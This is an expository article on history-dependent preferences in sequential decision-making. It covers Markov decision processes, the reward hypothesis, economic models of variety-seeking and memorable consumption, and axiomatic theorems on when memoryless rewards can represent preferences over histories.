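# History-dependent preferences and goals in sequential decision models

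## Markov models and what they assume about goals

History-dependent preferences are preferences about the future that vary with what has already happened. A person who ate pizza yesterday may want soup today, and someone who has made a promise has a reason to act that a stranger in the same position lacks. Much of the theory of such preferences starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model that seems to leave them out. Engineers, economists and computer scientists use MDPs to model sequences of choices. In its usual form, an MDP scores each step by what happens at that step and adds up the scores. A goal that concerns the past fits this form only if the description of the present includes the part of the past that matters.

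### The model and its vocabulary

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook on learning from rewards by trial and error, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the situation in which it has to choose, and here there are only two states, battery high and battery low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the battery is low, to recharge.

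A *transition probability*, p(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run out, and somebody then has to rescue the robot. The *reward*, r(s, a, s′), is a number attached to the step. The robot gets 1 for each can, −3 for a rescue and 0 for a trip to the charger.

A complete run of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and the part of it up to a given moment is the *history*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some time t onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

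Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. One of the textbook's exercises shows how γ affects an agent's choice between two cycles that repeat forever. The first gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The first is better at γ = 0, the second is better at γ = 0.9, and they are equally good at γ = 0.5. In a task that ends after finitely many steps, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

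A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* of a policy is the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows the policy from there on:

vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The return has a convenient property: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Today's return is the next reward plus the discounted return from tomorrow. Taking expectations on both sides gives the *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

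vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γvπ(s′)]

For the best achievable value, v⋆, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

v⋆(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv⋆(s′)]

The can-collecting robot has two states, so this is two equations in two unknowns. The solution determines what the robot should do at every step of an infinite future.

### Three assumptions under one word

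The word "Markov" can refer to an assumption about the world, about the goal, or about how the agent chooses. People often make all three assumptions at once, and can easily move from one to another without noticing.

The world's dynamics are Markov if the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so that earlier states and actions add no information. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their book, Sutton and Barto advise reading this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If it doesn't, the modeller has chosen a state that contains too little information.

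The reward specifies the goal. A *Markov reward*, or memoryless reward, depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows it to be a function of the state, of the state and action, or of the state, action and next state, but not of the history. A *history-dependent reward*, also called a non-Markovian reward, may depend on everything that came before.

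A *Markov policy* chooses actions using only the present state, while a *history-dependent policy* may also use earlier states and actions. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, point out that "Markov" in the model's name refers to the transitions and rewards and does not restrict the policy. A decision maker in an MDP can therefore base actions on the history, and the resulting sequence of states need not be a Markov chain.

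Each assumption can hold while the others fail. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, described an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. The effects of the agent's movements depend on its current location, but whether a delivery deserves a reward depends on the past. Bacchus and colleagues thought this combination was common because it is usually easy to find states that make a robot's dynamics Markov, but harder to find natural rewards that are Markov. The formal version in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) keeps the ordinary transition probabilities and replaces the reward with a function on finite sequences of states.

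The same split appears in economics. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies a decision maker whose physical surroundings follow a Markov chain, but whose attitudes to time and risk depend on past states and past consumption. If that dependence has no limit, the decision maker may need the entire history to choose, even though the physical state is no more complex.

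The reward can also be memoryless when the dynamics are not. Suppose a vending machine jams after every third coin, and a customer who cannot see the count values each drink equally. The dynamics, described by what the customer sees, depend on history, but the reward does not. Both can also depend on history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process in which the next observation and the reward each depend on all observations and actions so far. In any of these settings, whether to use a memoryless policy is a separate choice. The coffee robot can follow one, but if its state holds no record of requests, it will treat people who asked and people who didn't the same way.

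So an engineer who has checked that the dynamics are Markov has learned nothing yet about whether a memoryless reward fits the goal.

### Why memoryless rewards are convenient

Abel and colleagues give several reasons for focusing on Markov rewards. Economists, psychologists and biologists already use numbers for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of a solar panel. Markov rewards are also standard in reinforcement learning. Finally, rewards on whole histories may be a poor target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

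The mathematical reason is *dynamic programming*, the family of methods that compute the value of each state from the values of its successors. The simplest version starts with any guess at v⋆, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 fifty passes leave at most about half a percent of the original error. The alternative is to compare policies one by one, but with 20 states and four actions in each, there are over a trillion deterministic memoryless policies, not counting policies with memory.

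Nobody needs to consider those. In a finite MDP with discounting some memoryless policy does at least as well, from every state, as any policy whatever. The proof in the lecture notes RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* rests on counting. Fix a starting state, and count how often a policy takes action a in state s, discounting later occasions:

ν(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

Under a memoryless reward the value of the policy is Σ r(s, a) ν(s, a), where r(s, a) is the expected reward of the step. Nothing else about the policy matters, including the order in which it does things. Now take a policy that uses its memory in some elaborate way, and build a memoryless one that picks each action in each state in proportion to those counts. Both policies have the same ν, and hence the same value. Memory cannot raise the return from that start. The Bellman equation for v⋆ then supplies a single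 memoryless policy that is best from all starts at once. (With a fixed final date, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain, as Puterman and Chan note, but still not on the history.)

With a history-dependent reward, this argument fails at its first step because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards. The Bellman equation over the original states also fails, because r(s, a, s′) no longer has a single value. Bacchus and colleagues concluded that, unless one first adds memory to the state, one would have to search among policies that map histories to actions, which takes a great deal of computation. With two options a day, for example, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 days.

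The convenience of reward functions is a reason to hope that they can express goals, but it is not evidence that they can. Recursive methods also don't always require a reward function. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that a problem can have optimal policies and recursive optimality equations even when no reward function can express the goal.

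### A diner who likes variety

A memoryless reward can fail even in a very small case. A diner eats pizza (P) or soup (S) each day, and their utility is the number of days on which the meal differs from the day before. The model has one state, the diner at the table, and two actions, so a memoryless reward consists of two numbers, x for pizza and y for soup.

| Four days | Changes of meal | Discounted sum of meal rewards |
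|---|---|---|
| PSPS | 3 | x + γy + γ²x + γ³y |
| SPSP | 3 | y + γx + γ²y + γ³x |
| PPSS | 1 | x + γx + γ²y + γ³y |
| SSPP | 1 | y + γy + γ²x + γ³x |

Without discounting, PSPS and PPSS both total 2x + 2y, because each contains two pizzas and two soups. The diner prefers PSPS by 3 to 1, so no choice of x and y can produce the diner's ranking.

Discounting makes the order of the meals count, but it still cannot represent the diner's preferences. The return of PSPS minus the return of PPSS is γ(1 − γ)(y − x), so PSPS has the higher return, as it should, if soup's reward y is greater than pizza's reward x. But the diner is indifferent between PSPS and SPSP, which both score 3, and their returns differ by (1 − γ)(1 + γ²)(x − y). With γ below 1, the returns are equal only if x = y, and then all sixteen four-day histories, including PPPP, have the same return.

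The exact tie isn't needed. Requiring only that PSPS beat PPSS and that SPSP beat SSPP is already contradictory, because the first implies y > x and the second implies x > y.

Letting the rewards vary with the date does not help either. Even if each day has its own values for pizza and soup, with any weights, PSPS and SPSP together have the same total as PPPP and SSSS, because each pair of histories contains one pizza and one soup on every day. The two varied histories therefore cannot both beat the two monotonous ones. Rewarding pizza on odd days and soup on even days would get the diner to eat PSPS, but it would rank SPSP last, below four days of pizza. The problem is adding up separate daily values, and no discount fixes it.

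The counting argument about memory also fails here. One diner tosses a coin on the first day and alternates meals from then on, while another tosses a coin every day. Each has an even chance of pizza on any given day, so every memoryless reward gives the two policies the same expected return. But over four days the first diner changes meals three times and the second 1.5 times on average, a difference due entirely to the first diner remembering the previous day's meal.

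Economists have long known about this kind of case. Their standard model of choice over time, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, adds up the utility of consumption in each period, weighting later periods by powers of 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the person's discount rate. This sum has the same form as the return, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ). In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) call the relevant assumption consumption independence. Under this assumption, a person's preference between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on where that person ate last night. They see "no compelling rationale" for it. Samuelson himself granted in 1952 that yesterday's wine would affect how a person trades wine against milk today, and Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the model from axioms in 1960, did not claim that the assumption was very realistic.

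### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning adopted the same additive form, and Richard Sutton made a much bolder claim about it. His *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected cumulative sum of a single number the agent receives, called the reward.

Sutton and Barto offer mostly practical support. Researchers have taught robots to walk with rewards proportional to forward motion, and to escape from mazes with a reward of −1 for every step spent inside. For chess, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In such cases, the situation when the reward is given normally determines what it should be. Chess has an exception, because a player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, and the board alone does not show that. Even many successes with tasks like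 these provide rather little evidence about promises or the diner. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that much of the history of rewards concerns their usefulness for computation and has little to do with how many goals they can express.

The diner's preference is consistent with the hypothesis as Sutton worded it, because his wording does not limit what the reward may depend on. If the reward is 1 on each day that the meal changes and 0 otherwise, the cumulative sum is exactly the diner's utility. However, that reward depends on yesterday's meal, which in the one-state model is part of the history. The hypothesis fails here only if the reward must be memoryless and the state cannot be changed. Theorists who test it therefore have to specify which rewards they allow, what the state contains, and which axioms a preference must satisfy for any such reward to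 represent it.

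## Different ways a goal can depend on the past

The diner who likes variety wants soup after pizza and pizza after soup. Whether this person's preferences change depends on what is being ranked. The diner's ranking of plans for future meals changes every day with the meals already eaten, but the diner always ranks complete histories of meals the same way, by how many times the dish changes.

### Complete histories and conditional preferences

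Write h for the history so far and f and g for two plans for the rest. If a utility function U ranks complete histories from beginning to end, the agent's *conditional preference* after h is

f ≽ₕ g if and only if U(h, f) ≥ U(h, g)

The symbol ≽ₕ means "at least as good, given h". Both options have the same past, so the comparison is only between their futures. U stays fixed, but the ranking of soup and pizza can change with h, as it does for the diner.

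A ranking of complete histories therefore determines every conditional preference, but conditional preferences don't determine the full ranking. Suppose Ann loses 10 units of utility if she breaks a promise, while Ben gains 10 if he keeps one. Helping a friend move house lowers either one's utility by 3. Once they have promised to help, both prefer helping by 7 units (Ann gets −3 instead of −10, Ben gets 7 instead of 0). If they have made no promise, both prefer staying at home by 3. Their conditional preferences are identical after either history, but Ann would rather not promise, while Ben would seek opportunities to make promises.

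Haskell starts from a *grand preference*, which ranks pairs of a history and a plan for what follows. It can compare pairs with different histories of the same length. Conditional preferences are the special case in which both pairs share a history. If we started from conditional preferences instead, each could be arbitrary, and we would need further assumptions to compare a plan after a traumatic history with the same plan after an elating one.

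Choices can reveal some of these comparisons. Ann and Ben control whether they promise, so one can ask them beforehand to rank complete plans, and their answers will differ. Suppose instead that chance alone decides between trauma and elation, with fixed probabilities. Adding 1,000 to the utility of everything that follows the trauma raises the expected utility of every plan by the same amount, so it changes no choice. Anyone who thinks preferences are just patterns of choice can object that this part of a grand preference has no content. The objection is weaker if preferences are mental states that cause choices, as many philosophers who write about preference change assume.

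### Four kinds of dependence

| Kind | What depends on the past | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility over complete histories | A fixed U ranks complete histories, and U is not a sum of step rewards | The diner counts changes of meal |
| Tastes that change with experience | Experience alters what the agent wants, so ≽ₕ varies with h | A student who dislikes opera comes to love it after two seasons |
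| Running total | U depends on the sum of gains so far, and not in a straight line | A street trader needs 100 by evening to pay the rent |
| Current holding | The agent prefers x to y when holding x, and y to x when holding y | The owner of a mug won't swap it for a pen, but would not have swapped the pen for the mug either |

These kinds overlap. The diner's and the student's conditional preferences both vary with the past, so that variation alone cannot distinguish a fixed utility from a changing taste. Asking the person in advance helps. On Monday the diner already agrees that soup will be better on Tuesday if Monday's meal is pizza. The student, however, may want any money left after those two seasons to be spent on football, even knowing that the later self will want opera. No single U can then represent both the earlier and the later ranking, because they order the same two complete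 histories in opposite ways.

If the student instead wants the later self to have whatever that self enjoys, a fixed utility over complete histories is enough. Models of habit often have this form, so one can describe them either as changing tastes or as a fixed preference over complete histories. A goal based on a running total is also a fixed utility over complete histories, in which a single number summarizes everything relevant about the past. Attachment to a current holding might come from a fixed dislike of swapping or from tastes that change with ownership.

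Whether U is a sum of step rewards also depends on the length of a step. *Memorable Consumption* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2016) uses meals as an example. If a step lasts an hour and each extra bite in that hour is worth a little less, a consumer who adds up hourly utilities will want to eat the same amount every hour, day and night. With day-long steps, the additive model is usually reasonable for food but still poor for vacations, because the value of a day off depends on the preceding weeks or months. Treating a whole lifetime as one step would make any preference additive, but the model would not predict when things happen within that lifetime.

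### Learning, hidden facts and present bias

People often change their choices because they have learned something. Suppose a commuter thinks a train line is equally likely to be bad, with half its trains late, or good, with a tenth of them late. By Bayes' rule, one late train raises the probability that the line is bad to 83 percent, and three in a row raise it to 99 percent. The commuter switches to the bus but still wants to get to work on time. Philosophers call this a *derived* change of preference, because it follows from new information and a more basic preference. In a *fundamental* change, the basic preference changes.

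People may switch between options to learn which is best or because they like variety, and both can occur in one experiment. *Taste for Variety* (Puig, 2022) describes studies of brand loyalty from the 1960s in which people chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products. At first they tried everything, as somebody looking for the best product should. Later, when they knew what they liked, they kept alternating among a few favourites, and only this later switching is evidence of a taste for variety.

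New information can also cause a fundamental change. After news of a death, somebody may lose all interest in parties, even though the news isn't evidence that parties have become worse. So one has to check whether, given what the person already wanted, the information gave them a reason to change, rather than just whether they learned something.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable underlying tastes can account for apparent changes in taste. On their view, people who give up last decade's jackets wanted social distinction all along, and different jackets now provide it. This is plausible for fashion, but Franz Dietrich and Christian List have pointed out that explaining changes this way in general requires the agent to hold beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described options, which is hard to believe of real people.

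Partial observation makes the past useful in a similar way. A doctor who cannot see an infection directly needs the whole series of test results, even if the only aim is the patient's health on each day. The standard model of such problems, the partially observed MDP, lets the doctor replace that series with a *belief state*, the current probabilities of the hidden conditions. The old results would no longer matter if a perfect scan became available, just as a commuter who knew exactly how reliable the line was would not need a record of past delays. The diner would still want to know what yesterday's meal was, even with complete information about today's soup, because the preference itself depends on that meal.

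This test can be hard to apply when one memory affects both beliefs and feelings. In one of Haskell's examples, a person's anxiety rises after a disaster and fades in normal times. The number that measures this anxiety is also the probability the person assigns to another disaster, and it directly lowers their well-being. An observer who sees only cautious behaviour may not be able to tell whether it comes from pessimism or from the unpleasantness of being anxious.

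The past can also limit what an agent can do. Someone who spent their savings in June can't afford to fly anywhere in July, but may want to as much as ever. The model's state must therefore include their bank balance, but their preference need not depend on the past.

*Present bias* is an extra preference for rewards that are available immediately. The usual model multiplies all later utility by an additional factor b, below 1:

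u₀ + b(γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …)

With b = ½ and γ = 1, the person prefers a reward of 100 today to 120 tomorrow, which is worth only 60 now. Seen from a month earlier, the two are worth 50 and 60, so the person prefers to wait. The preference reverses as the date approaches, whatever the person does during that month. As Puig notes, this model still assumes that past consumption has no effect on present utility, so it can't explain variety-seeking any better than ordinary discounting can. One person may be both present-biased and variety-seeking.

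Finally, a history-dependent policy can serve a memoryless goal. A taxi driver with two equally fast routes might alternate between them. The driver's actions depend on the past, but the driver would lose nothing by forgetting it and would stop alternating if one route became slightly slower. The diner, by contrast, wants variety and would accept a slightly worse meal to get it.

### Promises, revenge and repeated holidays

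Someone who values keeping promises for its own sake has a fixed utility over complete histories, as Ann and Ben do. Promising to carry a friend's furniture does not make them enjoy carrying it. Others keep promises only so that people will go on trusting them, and their goal can be memoryless, because the friend's expectations are part of the present situation. If a promise was made without witnesses to somebody who has since died, only the first motive still gives a reason to keep it.

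One could also argue that an agent who keeps a promise is responding to the present, because the promise created an obligation that exists now. This description makes the goal Markov, but only because it adds the obligation, which is a record of the past promise, to the state.

Fairness can also make a preference depend on the past. *Time for Memorable Consumption* (Minardi and Savochkin, 2023) discusses a version of economist Mark Machina's example, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about who gets it, unless her son had a treat yesterday, in which case she strictly prefers to give it to her daughter. A fixed preference for fair histories is enough to explain this, even if she doesn't enjoy remembering yesterday's treat and hasn't changed her mind about her children.

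Revenge could depend on the past in several ways. A shopkeeper who bans shoplifters may care only about future losses. Past theft is evidence about a customer, and the ban deters others, so a history-dependent policy serves a memoryless goal. Someone who has always believed that wrongs should be punished has a fixed utility over complete histories. A mild person who becomes vengeful after an insult, having earlier asked friends to restrain them if that ever happened, seems to have undergone a change of taste. To classify a case, it helps to know what the person wanted beforehand, and whether they would still retaliate if the wrongdoer were harmless and nobody would ever find out.

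People who have never repeated a holiday may also have different goals. In Puig's model, an option's utility is multiplied by a satiation factor each time a consumer chooses it, and the utility can recover while the consumer chooses other things. Suppose the factor is 0.5, and a beach is worth 10, the mountains 7 and a lake 3. After one trip, the beach is worth 5, so somebody who considers only the next trip chooses the mountains. The following year, the beach is worth at least 5 and the mountains 3.5, so this person returns to the beach. Somebody with a rule against repeats goes to the lake instead. Somebody who was only trying to find the best place visits each once, then settles on the beach.

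The rule against repeats is a fixed preference over complete histories. Under the test of asking in advance, satiation is also a fixed preference, like the diner's. This is more debatable, because experience lowers the person's enjoyment, which resembles a change in taste. But Puig's forward-looking consumer anticipates this effect and maximizes one fixed sum over the whole stream of consumption.

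### Valuing a memory

Couples sometimes spend a quarter of their annual income on a wedding. Gilboa and colleagues found this hard to explain with the standard additive model, in which people typically spread their spending evenly. The spending is more puzzling in models where people judge consumption against what they are used to, because a spectacular honeymoon will make everything afterwards seem worse. Gilboa and colleagues call goods like weddings *memorable*, and proposed that couples are also paying for the years they will spend looking at albums and telling stories.

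Minardi and Savochkin give the theory a general form. If cₜ is consumption at time t, the value of a life is

V = Σₜ γᵗ [u(cₜ) + M(cₜ₋₁, …, c₀)]

where u is the utility of consuming something now and M is the utility of remembering what came before. M may be negative for bad memories. It is added to u and does not change it, so the past affects well-being without affecting tastes.

The main axiom expresses this through choices on the last day of life, when no time remains to remember anything. It requires the ranking of options for that day to be the same after every history. If somebody prefers *Swan Lake* to *The Nutcracker*, they must still prefer it on their last night, even if they saw *Swan Lake* the night before. This rules out habit and a taste for variety. Another axiom implies that the ranking of two earlier streams of consumption cannot depend on what the person will consume on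 the last day, which rules out pleasure in anticipation. With some standard assumptions, these axioms determine γ, u and M uniquely, apart from a common scale for u and M, so in principle one can infer from people's choices which experiences they find memorable.

Under this theory, valuing a memory is a fixed preference over complete histories, but it may not require a history-dependent reward. Suppose a holiday is worth 10 at the time, and its memory is worth 4 after one year, 2 after two years, and half as much each year after that, whatever else the person has done. With γ = 0.9 and no final date, the memories are together worth about 6.5 at the time of the holiday. A memoryless reward of about 16.5 on that date therefore ranks every plan the same way as rewarding the holiday and each year's memory separately.

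The past affects choice when one memory affects another. In one of Minardi and Savochkin's examples, an experience is memorable only to the extent that it exceeds a reference level, which is a weighted average of earlier experiences. If the latest experience has a weight of ½ and the reference level starts at zero, three successive dinners of quality 8 leave memories worth 8, 4 and 2. If the person skips one period after the first dinner, the next dinner leaves a memory worth 6 instead of 4. The value of a dinner therefore depends on earlier experiences, which gives the person a reason to save good dinners for special occasions.

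Gilboa and colleagues' most general formula also includes models of habit, so an effect that fits the formula need not come from memory. In typical predictions, habit strengthens the motive to keep consumption smooth, while memorable goods lead to occasional large expenses. In a 2019 version of their paper, Minardi and Savochkin described a case where people spend more and save less when young, because they have few memories and are building up a stock of them.

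This affects how economists interpret uneven spending. Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite estimated the welfare loss from fluctuations in household consumption caused by income shocks. Their estimate fell from 20.4 to 12.3 percentage points when they took memorable goods into account, since a household still benefits from last year's wedding in a year when it spends little. The estimate depends on how the researchers divided goods into memorable and ordinary ones. Minardi and Savochkin would instead infer that division from each person's choices.

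## When preferences over histories reduce to memoryless rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a memoryless reward can represent an agent's fixed utility over complete histories. Four standard axioms about gambles guarantee a reward of some kind, and a fifth axiom, about time, makes that reward memoryless. The diner who likes variety satisfies the first four axioms but fails the fifth.

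### Four axioms about gambles

A *lottery* over histories gives each of them a probability. If A and C are lotteries, pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for ranking lotteries of any kind:

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B.
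- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

A ranking of lotteries satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. To construct u, we can set the utility of the best history to 1 and the worst to 0. By continuity, each other history has a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that history and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst, and this p is its utility. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but any other such function for the same ranking is u multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant.

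The four axioms don't involve time, and they treat a history as just an outcome, like an apple or a banana. For example, a diner who ranks lotteries over histories by the expected number of times the meal changes satisfies all four.

The axioms are nevertheless enough to produce a reward. Call one observation together with the action taken an *event*, t, and write h·t for the history h followed by t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the utility it adds:

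r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards along a history, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last utilities remain. If the empty history ε has utility 0, the total is the utility of the whole history. For example, as the diner eats PPSP, the utilities after each step are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the four rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

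Sutton's reward hypothesis is therefore true of every agent that satisfies the four axioms, provided that rewards may depend on the whole past. This is trivial, because each reward is just the utility that a step adds to the history, and anyone who can't work out what a history is worth can't work out the reward either. Bowling and colleagues note that computing the reward generally requires complete memory of the history, which may be beyond a bounded agent and even a bounded observer who provides the rewards. Specifying the reward is no easier, because a designer would have to assign a number to every possible history.

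The same cancellation works for rewards learned from data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to split any score for a whole trajectory into step rewards, provided each state identifies everything that came before it.

### An axiom about time

To get a memoryless reward, we need to restrict what an event can do to preferences about everything after it. Write t·A for the lottery A with the event t put in front of every history. *Temporal gamma-indifference* requires that each event t has a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that, with p = 1/(1 + γ(t)), for all A and B

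p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A

This is less forbidding than it looks. Take the expected utility of each side and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The difference u(A) − u(B) measures how strongly the agent prefers A to B. Putting t in front of both may leave that strength unchanged or reduce it, possibly to zero, but it can't reverse the preference or create one where there was none. The version with lotteries is more complicated because it is stated only in terms of the agent's preferences, so one could test it without knowing u.

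Suppose that γ(t) = 1, where t is an hour's wait. A fair coin decides whether a person attends a concert or a dull lecture, and one of the two will start an hour late. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent to which event is delayed, because the chance of waiting is the same either way and the wait is equally bad before either event. If γ(t) = 0, nothing after t matters, as when a game has ended.

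### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking of lotteries over finite histories satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), each depending on the event alone, such that u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly gives a discounted sum, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, in which the discount can vary between events. If γ(t) is the same for every event, the sum is the ordinary return. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to that special case by requiring one fixed factor.

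Given the axioms, when A is a history h and B is the empty history, the difference equation becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the recursion. Conversely, if the recursion holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h. Equating this expression for any two histories h₁ and h₂ and rearranging gives the difference equation, and taking expectations extends it to lotteries.

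A designer therefore needs only the utilities of histories with one or two events. The reward is r(t) = u(t), and the discount is γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If u(t) is 0, the designer has to use a different second event to calculate the discount. The two meals require four numbers, a reward and a discount for each, however many days the histories last.

Now try this on the diner. After one day there have been no changes of meal, so the histories P and S tie at 0. Put a pizza in front of each, and PS scores 1 while PP scores 0. The axiom would require

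1 − 0 = γ(P) × (0 − 0)

which no value of γ(P) satisfies. A preference has appeared from a tie. Letting the discount depend on the event therefore gives the diner no more help than letting it depend on the date did.

The same problem arises without a tie. Suppose each pizza is worth an extra 0.1, so that P is worth 0.1 more than S. After a first pizza, PP is worth 0.2 and PS is worth 1.1, so PP is worth 0.9 less than PS, and γ(P) would have to be −9. Ann's promise to help her friend move creates the same problem. It changes a 3-unit preference for staying at home into a 7-unit preference for helping, which would require a factor of −7/3.

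### Two earlier routes

Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier papers, which derived nearly the same recursion from conditions that are easier to read. Both papers relied on the fact that u is unique apart from its zero and unit, meaning that any other utility function that ranks all lotteries in the same order must be a positive multiple of u plus a constant.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add one axiom to the four, which they call *memorylessness*. Let τ be any trajectory that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start from s. Then

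τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M

It follows that u(t·L) and u(L) rank the possible futures identically, so one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0

A model with these two numbers for each transition is an *affine-reward MDP*. The multiplier m(t) can be larger than 1. In a quiz show, for example, a card might double everything a contestant wins afterwards. The reward for a later answer then depends on whether the contestant has drawn the card, so it is history-dependent in the usual sense. But a contestant who forgot about the card would still make the right choices, because doubling all later winnings doesn't change which option is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove in general that if the values of policies exist, some memoryless policy is optimal. To get the plain undiscounted sum, with m(t) = 1 everywhere, they need a stronger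 axiom, *additivity*, under which the past can't scale later rewards.

The doubling card violates temporal gamma-indifference, which limits the factor to at most 1. Temporal gamma-indifference also allows a factor of 0, so an event can leave the agent indifferent among all possible continuations, which memorylessness doesn't allow. Bowling and colleagues state that the two axioms become equivalent if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upward, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive.

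Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from *prospects* instead of trajectories. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy. He uses prospects because a trajectory omits what the agent would have done in situations it didn't encounter, such as a dangerous area it risked entering but happened to avoid. The drawback is that some of the comparisons are hypothetical, since a real agent only chooses between prospects that start from its current state.

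Pitis assumes at the outset that preferences over prospects do not depend on the date or the history. He then adds three axioms to the usual four:

- Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
- *Dynamic consistency*: if the agent prefers one plan to another before taking an action, it still does just after taking it.
- *Horizon continuity*: following a policy for n steps and then switching to any other becomes as good as never switching, in the limit as n grows.

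The result is a version of the Bellman equation:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

Here aΠ means taking action a and then following Π. The factor Γ(s, a) is positive and may exceed 1 at some steps.

The opening assumption, rather than dynamic consistency, removes the past from this equation. Haskell also has a dynamic consistency axiom, but in his version each later comparison uses an updated summary of the past. The diner is dynamically consistent too, because on Tuesday they still want what they planned on Monday.

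| | What the agent ranks | Condition that removes the past | Factor on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Pairs of a state and a policy | Preferences do not depend on date or history | Any positive number, with discounting in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over trajectories | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over histories | Temporal gamma-indifference | From 0 to 1 |

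Pitis argues that a varying discount factor is worth the trouble, using the example of a walker who follows a cliff forever. The walker can jump down from one of three parallel paths to the next but can never climb back. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping to the low path immediately is worth 80, and taking one more step on the middle path first is worth 70. From the high path, going down as fast as possible is worth 70, and taking one more step on the high path first is worth 60.

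With a fixed discount factor γ, the reward must be 70 − 80γ for a step on the middle path and 60 − 70γ for a step on the high path. The middle-path reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so any fixed discount factor below 1 ranks the middle path forever above the high path forever. At γ = 0.9, for example, their values are −20 and −30. The walker has the opposite preference, valuing them at 0 and 50. Discount factors of 0.875 for steps on the middle path and 0.5 for steps on the high path, with suitable rewards, reproduce all the walker's values.

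The economists Meyer and Epstein had derived the same recursion with a factor of at most 1. They required every conceivable sequence, including one action repeated forever, to have a utility within fixed bounds, and a factor above 1 would make some of those utilities grow without bound. Pitis replies that many such sequences can't happen, and that a chess player needn't have an opinion about a game in which a player plays e4 on every move. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time. Even with a factor of 1.2 for each attempt, the plan of staying on the high path as long as possible has a finite value, 182.5, because the chance of never slipping is zero.

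A memoryless reward with a fixed discount can still make the best behaviour optimal. Pitis shows that if some memoryless policy is optimal, then for any γ below 1 exactly one memoryless reward gives that policy, and every one-step departure from it, its true value. In the walker's case, this reward correctly makes going down at once optimal. But it may rank two inferior plans in the wrong order, which matters for an agent that never finds the best one.

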